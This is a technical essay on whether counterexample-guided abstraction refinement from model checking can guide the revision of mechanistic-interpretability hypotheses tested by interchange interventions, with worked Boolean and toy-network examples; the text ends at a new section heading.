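# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement as a model for revising interpretability hypotheses

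## Abstraction refinement in model checking and interchange interventions on neural networks

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a technique from model checking, which uses software to check automatically whether a hardware or software design has a stated property. Many designs are too large to check directly, so CEGAR checks a simplified version first. If the simplified version violates the property, the tool tests whether the same violation can occur in the real design. If it can't, the simplification dropped a detail that mattered, so the tool restores enough detail to rule the violation out and checks again. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced the method in a 2000 conference paper, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*.

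Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, has a problem that looks similar. Its researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out internally. They often state their hypothesis as a high-level model, a small causal model with a few named variables. A common test is the interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its internal activity with activity from a second input, and compares the output with the high-level model's prediction. When the two differ, something in the hypothesis is wrong, and the researcher has to decide what to change.

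Those failures might guide the revision of a hypothesis in the same way that spurious violations guide refinement in CEGAR. No published study appears to apply CEGAR, under that name, to causal hypotheses about neural networks, so the comparison is an analogy. Each part of it needs to be tested separately, which requires a fairly exact understanding of both procedures.

### State explosion and existential abstraction

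A model checker works on a graph whose vertices are the states of a system and whose edges are its one-step transitions. Some states are initial, and every state has labels for the basic facts that hold in it. The property to check is a formula of temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of states, such as "on every path the light eventually turns red". The checker either confirms that the graph satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, typically a path through the graph that violates it.

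The difficulty is the size of the graph. Two variables with four values each and a one-bit reset signal give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and every further bit doubles the number. A circuit with 500 latches, which are storage elements holding one bit each, has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Model-checking researchers call this the state explosion problem. In 1987, Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, helped address this by proposing to represent transitions implicitly, as compressed Boolean functions, instead of listing them. His method handled some examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised this to more than 10¹²⁰, but it still could not handle large industrial designs.

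Abstraction is the other part of the answer. Call the full design the concrete system. An abstraction function h assigns each concrete state to one abstract state, so that an abstract state is simply a group of concrete ones. What remains is to say which transitions the groups have. CEGAR builds on existential abstraction, which Clarke, Grumberg and David Long had developed by 1994, and its rule is generous:

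The abstract model has a transition from A to B exactly when at least one concrete state in A has a transition to a concrete state in B.

By the same rule, an abstract state is initial when at least one of its members is. Every path of the concrete system therefore has a counterpart in the abstraction, but an abstract path may have no concrete counterpart. The abstraction does not record which member of A the system occupies, so an abstract path can enter A at one member and leave for B from another. This makes existential abstraction an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the concrete system and perhaps others.

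Clarke and colleagues give a traffic light as the smallest example. The real light cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the abstraction keeps red and merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, and the abstraction contains the endless path red, go, go, go, and so on. The real light always turns red again, but this path violates that property in the abstraction. The path is a spurious counterexample, meaning a violation that the abstraction allows but the concrete system cannot produce.

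The abstraction can err in only one direction. If a property of the form "on every path, such and such holds" is true of the abstraction, it is also true of the concrete system, because the abstraction includes every concrete path. This guarantee is called soundness, and its proof matters most for deciding when a loop may stop. The guarantee requires the formula to belong to ACTL\*, a fragment of temporal logic that allows "for every path" but not "there exists a path" and applies negation only to basic facts. It also requires all states in a group to agree on every basic fact that the formula mentions.

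CEGAR also needs an initial abstraction, which the tool builds from the program text. It collects the conditions that control what the program does, along with those in the property, and groups two states together when each condition has the same truth value in both. For example, if variables x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine combinations fall into five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group because x = y is true of both and the other two conditions are false of both.

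### The loop and its replay step

With those pieces in place, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Abstract: build the initial abstraction.
2. Check: run a model checker on the abstraction. If the property holds there, it holds of the concrete system, and the procedure stops.
3. Replay: if the checker returns an abstract counterexample, trace it through the concrete system. If some concrete path follows it all the way, the violation is real. The tool reports it and stops.
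4. Refine: if no concrete path follows it, the counterexample is spurious. Split an abstract state so that the abstract path disappears, and go back to the check.

Earlier work had used counterexamples to improve abstractions, beginning with Robert Kurshan's localization reduction in the early 1990s. Kurshan's method could only leave a variable out or restore it in full, whereas CEGAR can distinguish some of a variable's values and leave others merged. Each refinement therefore changes little, and the abstraction stays small.

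The replay step is where the loop gets its information. Suppose the checker returns an abstract path A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. The tool starts with S₁, the initial concrete states that belong to A₁. It then computes, for each later position,

Sᵢ = Img(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ h⁻¹(Aᵢ)

Here Img(Sᵢ₋₁) is the set of states the system can reach in one step from Sᵢ₋₁, and h⁻¹(Aᵢ) is the set of concrete states in Aᵢ. So Sᵢ contains the concrete states the system can reach by following the abstract path for i positions. If the last set is non-empty, a concrete path exists and the counterexample is real. If Sᵢ is the first empty set, Aᵢ₋₁ is the failure state, the last abstract state the concrete system can reach while following the path.

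Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, in four groups of three. The abstract counterexample passes through all four groups in order. Replay gives S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6}, S₃ = {9} and then nothing. The failure state is the third group, {7, 8, 9}, and its members play three different roles:

- State 9 is a dead-end state. The replay reaches it, but it has no step into the fourth group.
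- State 7 is a bad state. It does have a step into the fourth group, which is why the abstraction contains that transition, but the replay never reaches it.
- State 8 is irrelevant. The replay does not reach it, and it has no step into the fourth group either.

The abstraction wrongly groups states 9 and 7 together, since the path enters the group at 9 and leaves it from 7. Any split that separates the dead-end states from the bad states removes the counterexample.

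The irrelevant states can go on either side of a split, so several splits can be correct but produce different numbers of pieces. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the fuller journal version of 2003, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues show a group of nine states that one correct split divides into six pieces and another into four. The coarsest split is preferable because it keeps the abstraction smallest, but they prove that finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The irrelevant states make the problem hard. Without them, there is a single coarsest split, and a fast algorithm finds it. The tool therefore groups the irrelevant states with the bad ones, runs the fast algorithm, and accepts a split that may be finer than necessary.

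When a counterexample loops forever, like the traffic light's, the tool first unrolls the loop into a finite path, then replays that path. Clarke and colleagues show that if the smallest group on the loop contains n concrete states, n + 1 unrollings are enough. A concrete path that follows the loop that many times must visit some state in that group twice, and the repeated state closes a real loop.

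### A worked example

A system with five Boolean variables shows the whole cycle. It receives o1, o2 and o3 as inputs, computes o4 = o1 AND o2, and then computes o5 = o4 OR o3. The formulas come from *Bucketing the Good Apples*, in which Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small to perform the same task. Here the formulas describe a small program. Its state consists of o1, o2 and o3 at the start, o4 and o3 in the middle, and only o5 at the end, which makes 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 concrete states.

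The property to check is that o5 is never true if o1 and o3 are both false at the start. It holds because o4 is false whenever o1 is false, and o5 cannot be true when o3 and o4 are both false.

One coarse abstraction records o1 and o3 at the input, ignoring o2, then only o3 in the middle and o5 at the end. It must keep o1, o3 and o5 where the property refers to them, but it need not keep o4. It has 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 abstract states.

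The checker finds a violation. The abstract state "o1 false, o3 false" leads to the middle state "o3 false", which has two concrete members, one with o4 false and one with o4 true. The member with o4 true leads to "o5 true", and under existential abstraction one such member is enough for a transition. So the abstraction contains a path from "o1 false, o3 false" through "o3 false" to "o5 true". Replaying this path gives the following.

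| Abstract state on the path | Concrete members | Members that the replay reaches |
|---|---|---|
| o1 false, o3 false | o2 false; o2 true | both |
| o3 false | o4 false; o4 true | o4 false only |
| o5 true | o5 true | none |

The replay fails at the last step, so the counterexample is spurious and "o3 false" is the failure state. It contains two concrete states. The one with o4 false is the dead-end state, which the replay reaches and from which o5 can only be false. The one with o4 true is the bad state, which has the step to "o5 true" but which no input with o1 false can produce. There are no irrelevant states. To separate the two states, the refinement has to distinguish o4 true from o4 false, which adds o4 to the abstraction.

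On the second check, "o1 false, o3 false" leads only to the middle state in which o3 and o4 are both false, and that state leads only to "o5 false". The property is therefore verified after one refinement, without using o2. The refinement added only the one internal distinction that this property depends on.

The state with o4 true and o3 false is "bad" only relative to this path. It is an ordinary state of the system, which occurs whenever o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false. Suppose somebody claims that o5 is never true when o3 is false, whatever the value of o1. With the original coarse abstraction, the checker returns a path from "o1 true, o3 false" through "o3 false" to "o5 true". The last transition is the same one that caused the earlier replay to fail. This time the replay succeeds, because the starting group includes an input with o2 true, which makes o4 true and then o5 true. The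 counterexample is therefore real, and the claim is false however much the abstraction is refined. Whether a counterexample is spurious depends on the whole path, so checking a single transition is not enough.

### The Fujitsu test

Clarke and colleagues built the method into NuSMV, an existing model checker, and tried it on a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing. They wanted to verify that bus transactions worked correctly. The chip combined a co-processor for multimedia instructions, a graphics controller, input and output units, and five bus bridges, which connect parts of a chip that run at different speeds or use different protocols. Its description was about 61,500 lines of Verilog, a hardware description language.

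Much of the simplification happened by hand before CEGAR started. According to the journal version by Clarke and colleagues, leaving out three operational units unrelated to the buses reduced the design to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then abstracted away the data path, leaving about 500 latches, which correspond to about 350 variables. The tools received this reduced design, translated into 9,500 lines of the checker's input language.

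Two of the leading model checkers of the time failed on it: a version of SMV by Bwolen Yang and colleagues, and NuSMV, which the team had strengthened with a standard reduction that removes variables with no influence on the property. The CEGAR tool abstracted 144 of the variables and completed the verification after three refinement steps, on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro with one gigabyte of memory. It also exposed a previously unknown bug.

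Three refinements is few for a design of that size, which suggests that the initial abstraction, taken from the program's conditions, was already close to what the properties required. But this is a single industrial case, and the hand simplification makes it weaker evidence for full automation than the figure of 61,500 lines suggests. The gains on other designs varied widely. Compared with the strengthened NuSMV, running time fell to about a fortieth on an industrial design with 190 variables, to a little under a quarter on a model of the PCI bus, and to about six sevenths on a benchmark named "guidance".

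### Causal models and alignments

Model checking and interpretability are both mathematically related to abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Clarke and colleagues remark that many abstraction techniques in verification are applications of it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory behind interchange interventions and observe that abstract interpretation is a special case of their framework, in which each high-level variable corresponds to one low-level variable instead of a set. These connections show that the two fields work with related kinds of objects, but not that the CEGAR loop carries over to interpretability.

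The basic object on this side is the causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The two formulas for o4 and o5 make up a causal model. A neural network is also a causal model, with its inputs, internal activations and outputs as variables and its weights and activation functions supplying the mechanisms. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by fixing the variable at a chosen value, and everything downstream is recomputed.

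To claim that a network implements a high-level model, a researcher has to specify where it does so, using an alignment. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as having two parts. The first assigns each high-level variable X a set of low-level variables, Π(X), and these sets don't overlap. Low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the hypothesis go into a leftover set. The second is a function τ that translates the values of Π(X) into values of X. Many activation patterns may translate into the same high-level value, much as many concrete states share one abstract state under h.

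The translation for inputs and outputs is a convention, since people decide what the number 1 stands for and how to read the network's answer, but the translation for intermediate variables has to be discovered. Researchers usually run the network and the high-level model on the same input and let the activations in Π(X) stand for the value that X takes. If two inputs produce identical activations in Π(X) but different values of X, no translation exists, and the hypothesis fails under that alignment before any further test.

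The exact relation between the two models goes by the name of constructive causal abstraction. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, x for an input and i for an intervention on the network that the alignment can translate. H is a constructive abstraction of L when, for every such x and i,

τ(Lᵢ(x)) = H₍τ₍ᵢ₎₎(τ(x))

The relation cannot hold partially; it holds only if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

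### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

Which interventions should a researcher try? Setting activations to arbitrary numbers is not much use, because most such numbers have no translation into a high-level value. An interchange intervention avoids this by using only activations that the network itself produces. It takes two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the model on the source and reads off the value of the chosen variables, then runs the model on the base with those variables fixed at the source's values. In the notation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, for a model M and variables X:

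II(M, s, X)(b) = the output of M on b, with X fixed at the value it has in M on s

An interchange intervention on a high-level model can be worked out by hand. In the five-variable system, suppose the base has o1 false, o2 true and o3 false, so that o4 and o5 are both false. Suppose the source has o1 and o2 true and o3 false, so that o4 is true. Interchanging o4 keeps the base's inputs but sets o4 to true, which makes o5 true. The claim that a certain set of activations in a network encodes o4 therefore implies that replacing those activations with the source's will change the network's output in the same way. Any other result is a failed intervention.

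A hypothesis normally faces many base–source pairs, and the summary statistic is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interventions on which the network and the high-level model agree. For N tested pairs (b, s) and one variable X,

IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[ τ(II(L, s, Π(X))(b)) = II(H, τ(s), X)(τ(b)) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. If source and base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the outputs of the two models. The informative pairs are the ones in which the two inputs differ.

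Papers calculate the score differently. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues average over all combinations of inputs. The 2025 theory uses a probability distribution over interventions, so the score depends on which interventions the researcher considers likely. Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the two models agree for every variable in the hypothesis. A perfect score means the same thing in each variant. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a score of 1 for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. This assumes that the tests covered every possible intervention, which is feasible only for toy examples. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Even this network has 81² = 6,561 base–source pairs for each variable, and 81³ = 531,441 interventions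 on both variables at once with a separate source for each. The two models agreed on all of them, as Geiger and colleagues had designed them to.

A network with two hidden units shows a failure in numbers. Geiger and colleagues use it to compute AND, the operation that produces o4 in the earlier example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the following mechanisms:

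h₁ = 0.940 x₁ − 0.342 x₂

h₂ = 0.342 x₁ + 0.940 x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, read as "true" if it is positive

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by that angle. The network gives the right answer on all four inputs.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.20 | false |
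| 1, 0 | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.08 | true |

The high-level model has two intermediate variables, V₁ and V₂, which copy the first and second inputs, and an output that is true when both are true. The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and V₁ is interchanged. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the predicted output is "true". In the network, h₁ takes the source's value of 0.598 while h₂ keeps the base's value of 0.940. The output is 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.26, which reads as "false", so the intervention fails to produce the predicted output.

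This is the only one of the sixteen base–source pairs for V₁ on which the network and the high-level model disagree, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94 per cent. A researcher who sampled only a handful of pairs could easily miss the failure and report a perfect score. Yet this one pair is enough to refute the claim that the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network under this alignment, and Geiger and colleagues call it a counterexample.

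### Distributed alignment search

The network does have the structure that the hypothesis describes, but the earlier test looked for it in individual units, and the hidden layer mixes the two inputs together. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, Y₁ and Y₂, which are exactly the first and second inputs. The researcher can then align V₁ with Y₁ and repeat the swap. The base has coordinates (0, 1), and replacing the first with the source's value of 1 gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h₁ = 0.598 and h₂ = 1.282. The output is now 0.08, which reads as "true", as predicted, and all sixteen pairs agree. Geiger and colleagues describe the earlier negative conclusion as spurious because the choice of coordinates was arbitrary.

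In this toy network anyone who has seen the weights can supply the right angle. Real networks offer no such hint, and earlier methods searched by brute force through hand-picked groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation instead. It applies to a layer, or some other chosen set of activations, and works with an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activations without stretching them. Each training step goes through the following moves:

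1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and multiply both sets of activations by R.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source. These k coordinates are the subspace aligned with the high-level variable.
3. Undo the rotation, put the result back in the network, and let the rest of the computation run.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same interchange, using cross-entropy, a standard measure of the distance between predicted and desired outputs.
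5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make that distance smaller.

With several high-level variables, each variable gets its own block of coordinates, and each block can take its values from a different source input. The remaining coordinates keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. Training changes only R, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The researcher picks the layer and k by hand, although a later variant, boundless DAS, also learns the size of the subspace.

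Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. They trained a small three-layer feed-forward network to perfect accuracy and asked whether it computes the two natural intermediate results, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent. The brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent, and the unrotated alignment closest to the one DAS learned reached 73 per cent, where chance is about 50. An investigator limited to individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network does not compute these intermediate results.

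The same experiment included a rival hypothesis, in which the only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. This algorithm solves the task equally well, since its final step can compute everything else. But it scored between 49 and 52 per cent in the network's first layer, even though DAS searched for the best alignment. So the method does not make every hypothesis fit, at least in a network this small. The scoring procedure favours high scores, however, because each score is the best of three training runs, measured on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation.

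An IIA depends on the network, the high-level model and the alignment, and DAS can improve only the alignment. If the high-level model lacks a variable, as the coarse abstraction of the five-variable system lacked o4, no rotation that DAS learns will add it.

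## What a failed intervention corresponds to in the verification loop

If some interventions still fail after DAS has found the best alignment it can, that suggests the high-level model is wrong. The closest parallel in CEGAR to such a failure is a failed replay, since both come from running the concrete system to check whether it does what a simpler model predicts.

The interpretability literature does not appear to spell out this correspondence, so the following table is an inference from how the two procedures work.

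| Part of the loop | In CEGAR | With interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete system | A program or circuit | A trained neural network |
| Abstraction function | h, which assigns every concrete state to a group | The translation τ, which covers only activations that some input produces |
| Abstract model | Computed from the program by the existential rule | A high-level model that a researcher proposes |
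| Property | A formula of temporal logic | Usually none, apart from agreement with the network |
| Checker | A model checker that searches the whole abstraction | The high-level model, evaluated on chosen base–source pairs |
| Counterexample | An abstract path that violates the property | A base–source pair with its predicted output |
| Replay | Tracing the path through the concrete system | Running the network with the swap |
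| Failed replay | The counterexample is spurious | A failed intervention |
| Refinement | Split an abstract state | Split a variable, change the alignment or restrict the inputs |

The match is worst for the property and the abstract model. The abstraction functions also differ. h assigns every concrete state to a group, whether or not that state is reachable. In their 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues leave τ undefined for activations that no input produces, so those activations have no counterpart in the high-level model.

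### Merged states

The case for the analogy is that both kinds of failure can have the same cause. Suppose a network computes the five-variable system, with o4 = o1 AND o2 and o5 = o4 OR o3, and one hidden layer carries only o3 and o4. A researcher proposes a high-level model with one intermediate variable, M, which copies o3 and is copied by the output. The alignment assigns the whole hidden layer to M. The layer has four possible states, which the hypothesis merges into two pairs because M ignores o4.

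Swapping the whole layer makes the network give the source's answer for every base. The high-level model predicts the source's value of o3. The prediction and the network's output agree for seven of the eight sources. For the remaining source, which has o1 and o2 true and o3 false, the prediction is "false" and the output is "true". This source fails with all eight bases, so 8 of the 64 pairs fail and the IIA is 87.5 per cent.

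The same grouping caused CEGAR's earlier error. When o3 is false, the output depends on o4, but M has the same value whether o4 is true or false. Changing the output's mechanism would not help, because three of the four sources that make M false lead to "false" and one leads to "true", so any single answer is wrong for at least one of them. The ceiling for this grouping is 87.5 per cent. Only a finer grouping can raise it, and CEGAR made one by separating o4 true from o4 false.

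Verification also has a precedent for replaying a counterexample by running the actual program. Kroening, Groce and Clarke (2004), in *Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement Via Program Execution*, describe CRunner, a tool that compiles and runs C programs. Whenever the program needs input, the abstract model supplies a value that should lead towards an error, and CRunner refines the abstraction if the run departs from the predicted path. In one example, a loop writes characters into a 100-character buffer without checking the length. CRunner found the overflow with only two calls to its computationally intensive abstraction and model-checking routines, because the program ran until the counter reached 100. Running a network with swapped activations serves much the same purpose. But CRunner also maintains a safe abstraction of the program, so when that abstraction contains no path to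 an error and no earlier branch is left to explore, it has proved the program correct, provided the program meets some conditions such as not using recursion.

A failed intervention also carries less information than a failed replay. CEGAR compares the two systems at every step of the path, so it can identify the abstract state to split. IIA compares only the outputs, so a failure shows that something went wrong at the swap or after it, but not where. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) makes a related criticism, that IIA does not directly test whether the internal representations are equivalent. The paper also proposes axioms for a valid interpretation, one of which limits the error each component may introduce. Checking each component separately would bring the test closer to CEGAR's replay, although small errors in the components can still compound.

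### The missing property

CEGAR begins with a claim about the concrete system, such as "o5 is never true if o1 and o3 are both false", and a counterexample that can be replayed on that system exposes a bug. An interpretability hypothesis usually comes with no such claim, so the loop's branch for real counterexamples has no counterpart. If an interchange intervention turns out as predicted, the researcher has found no bug and counts one more success towards the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

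The property to be verified could be agreement between the network and the high-level model. Every failed intervention is then a real counterexample, because the two disagree on that pair under that alignment. Geiger and colleagues use "counterexample" in this sense, but they apply "spurious" to their first, negative conclusion about the AND network, whereas in CEGAR the term describes the counterexample itself. The terms therefore don't map directly from one field to the other.

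Some interpretability procedures remove possible bugs before testing starts. Li and colleagues keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, to separate failures of the interpretation from the network's ordinary mistakes. Their network for the five-variable task had a test accuracy of 99.7 per cent, so the filter removed few inputs. The filter is sensible for their purpose, but it discards exactly the inputs on which a claim like "the network always computes o5 correctly" has real counterexamples.

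The bug branch applies again when researchers treat the high-level model as a specification. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a toy network for AND starts with an IIA of 81.25 per cent. Training it on the failed interventions raises the score to 100 per cent in a single update. Here researchers change the network to fit the hypothesis, as they would fix a faulty program to meet its specification. This works for building a network with a given structure, but not for finding out how an existing network works, because the training alters that network.

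For an existing network, the truth of the property must not depend on which explanation the researcher favours. The property might be a claim about behaviour, like the one about o5, or a more exact version of agreement. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a more readable form. Their property is that, for every activation pattern in a specified set, each coordinate of the replacement's output is within a tolerance δ of the original's. This is still agreement, but it specifies the cases and the tolerance, so a verifier can try to prove or refute it.

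Researchers in neighbouring areas have combined causal questions with stated properties. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) merges states that are equivalent for explaining a given property, in systems that involve both choice and chance. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) is closer to the CEGAR loop. Its procedure looks for the cause of a specified effect in an abstract model. If it finds none, it splits an abstract state and tries again, whereas CEGAR splits a state after finding a spurious violation. Any cause the procedure finds is provably also a cause in the concrete system.

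The forum post *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* informally proposes the closest approach to this loop within interpretability. It suggests building many verified abstractions, each exact on a limited domain, and using counterexample search to find mechanisms that an explanation has missed. The post rejects global guarantees such as "this model will never produce harmful output", arguing that even with a formal definition of "harmful", the input space of a frontier language model is beyond any foreseeable verification technique. If that is right, a property used in this loop needs to specify which inputs it covers.

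### Behaviour that the high-level model leaves out

A CEGAR abstraction can allow behavior that the concrete system lacks, but the existential rule prevents it from omitting behavior that the system has. A deterministic high-level model can make both errors in a single prediction. In the failed interventions on M, the model predicts "false", which the network does not produce, and omits "true", which the network does produce. Only the incorrect inclusion of "false" has an equivalent in CEGAR.

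The omission matters when someone uses the high-level model to check a property. The earlier claim that o5 is never true when o3 is false holds in the model with M, because M copies o3 and the output copies M. The claim is false of the network, so the check returns "verified" for a false claim, even though the hypothesis agrees with the network on seven of eight interventions. An existential abstraction with the same two groups would have returned a possible violation for the tool to replay.

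Choosing better mechanisms cannot always repair this. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) shows that a deterministic system may have no deterministic description at a coarser level. In one example, X ranges from 1 to 100, Y always equals X, and a coarser variable Z records only whether X is at most 40. Once Z replaces X, each value of Z is compatible with many values of Y. Adding variables can always restore determinism mathematically, but Beckers argues that in such cases the added variables would correspond to nothing real. Whether the problem arises depends on which values the abstraction merges. The theory of Geiger and colleagues allows only mechanisms that return a single value, so under that theory a researcher who merges the wrong values has no correct high-level model to propose.

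### Derived and guessed abstractions

In CEGAR, the existential rule determines every abstract transition, and Kroening and colleagues describe the resulting abstraction as safe "by construction". In interpretability, the researcher chooses the variables and mechanisms, and DAS or another search then fits the alignment to data. This process does not guarantee that the result is an over-approximation.

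The difference arises because a program's text contains conditions such as x < y, which give CEGAR its first groups. A weight matrix contains nothing that plays this role so plainly, so researchers bring in candidate concepts from their own understanding of the task. They do this even though the network's weights are fully available and, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and manipulate its internal variables with perfect precision.

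In HYVE, a system from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a language-model agent observes a component of a network and proposes a short claim in English about its role. The agent writes down which results would support the claim and which would refute it, then runs an experiment and decides whether the claim is supported or refuted. If it is refuted, the agent adds the failed claim to its context and proposes another.

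Failures drive HYVE's loop, and refuted guesses may well help the agent make better ones. The loop still differs from refinement because a new claim may divide the network's activity entirely differently from the old one. A CEGAR split keeps every distinction the abstraction had already made, so a spurious path removed by one split cannot return later. HYVE's loop has no comparable guarantee. The method of Li and colleagues is more like CEGAR in this respect, because in their logic task each revision divides a variable already in the hypothesis. It still needs a person to supply the task and a candidate hypothesis.

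### A set-valued high-level model

One way to restore the missing over-approximation is to let a mechanism return a set of values that contains every output the network might produce. This is a suggestion, as no published work appears to propose it for interchange interventions.

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) already provides the formalism. It defines causal models in which a mechanism maps the values of a variable's causes to a set of possible values for the variable. A deterministic model is the special case in which every set has one member. Joseph Halpern, who helped develop the standard theory, suggested this generalisation in 2000 but did not carry it out.

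To build such a model for a network, fix an alignment and a collection T of tested runs, each consisting of a base b and an intervention i. For each value v of the high-level variable, collect the outputs that the network gave when the aligned activations had that value:

F(v) = { τ(Lᵢ(b)) : (b, i) is in T, and the high-level variable has value v in that run }

This is the existential rule with "at least one tested run" in place of "at least one concrete state". It gives the following result for the network with the single variable M.

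| M | Output in the deterministic hypothesis | Outputs in the set-valued model |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | false, true |
| true | true | true |

The set-valued model already contains the outcome of every tested intervention, so none of them can fail against it and drive a revision. A model that allowed every output for every value of M would also pass all the tests, but it would be useless. The set-valued model therefore needs a stated property to check, which gives a reason to split some sets and not others.

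Three properties of the same network show how this would work:

- "o5 is true whenever o3 is true." The set for M true contains only "true", so the property holds without any split, although the original hypothesis had an IIA of only 87.5 per cent.
- "o5 is never true if o1 and o3 are both false." The set for M false contains "true", so the model allows a violation. The replay runs the network on the two inputs with o1 and o3 false, and both give "false". The violation is spurious, and splitting M by the value of o4 removes it.
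- "o5 is never true when o3 is false." The model allows a violation here as well. The replay finds one input that produces it, with o1 and o2 true. The counterexample is real, and no split will remove it.

As in CEGAR, replay can again show that a counterexample is either real or spurious. What used to count as a failed intervention is now a second member of one of the sets, and whether it matters depends on the property being checked.

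The replay has to use ordinary inputs, because an interchange can itself cause the violation that the replay is meant to rule out. For example, if the base has o1 and o3 false, swapping in the hidden layer from the source with o1 and o2 true and o3 false makes the output "true". In CEGAR's terms, the swap has moved the network from a dead-end state to a bad one. The claim about o1 and o3 therefore holds for the network's ordinary behaviour but not for its behaviour under intervention, so anyone stating the property has to specify which behaviour it covers.

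"Refinement" also has different meanings in Beckers and in CEGAR. For Beckers, one model refines another if both have the same variables and causal graph and each set in the first lies within the matching set in the second. Deleting the output "true" from the set for M false would count as refinement in this sense, but it would bring back the original error because the network does produce that output. CEGAR instead splits the value of M, which makes the sets smaller.

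Set-valued models with several variables allow behavior that nobody has observed, as CEGAR's abstractions do. Beckers's example from 2025 has a second variable, A, which, like Y, always equals X. When Z records that X is at most 40, Y and A each have 40 possible values. Two separate mechanisms allow 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations, but only the 40 with Y equal to A ever occur. Checking a property such as "Y and A are always equal" would therefore produce a spurious counterexample, which the replay would have to rule out.

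### Untested inputs

The construction's main weakness is that each set covers only the tested runs. Further tests can add members to F(v) but never remove any, so an observed set is a lower bound on the true set, not the upper bound that soundness requires.

Even very large experiments leave this gap open. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers six versions of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For each version, the experimenters chose 14 of the 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. They tested all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which makes 33.6 million interventions per model. Sets drawn from a table of the results would be exact for those heads and prompt pairs, but would guarantee nothing about other prompts or the other 130 heads.

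Sets of outputs can be just as misleading when each has only one member. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes an algorithm with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, tested only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). X₁ causes the output, but a high-level model with X₂ as the cause passes every test because the two inputs never differ. That model then makes a wrong prediction on a new input. Recording the set of outputs observed for each value of X₂ would not reveal the mistake, since each set would have only one member.

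The set-valued model adds no proof about the tested runs, because anyone could check the property directly against the recorded outputs. CEGAR's abstraction saves work because the tool computes it from the program without visiting every concrete state, whereas here the researcher has to complete all the runs before building the model. The model is still useful for diagnosis, since it shows which abstract values have several outcomes and which of those affect the property.

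An upper bound on the largest difference between a replacement network and the original must account for inputs that nobody has run. Ladner and Althoff use adversarial attacks, which search for bad cases, to find a lower bound on this difference, and a verifier to find an upper bound that holds for every activation pattern in a given set. For one replacement network at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified difference was below 1, about as large as the change that the altered inputs caused in the original model. The bounds widened in later layers. Their verifier cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they treat each layer separately and build its set from sampled activation patterns, without proving that the set contains every pattern the earlier layers could produce.

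## Finding failed interventions and deciding what they refute

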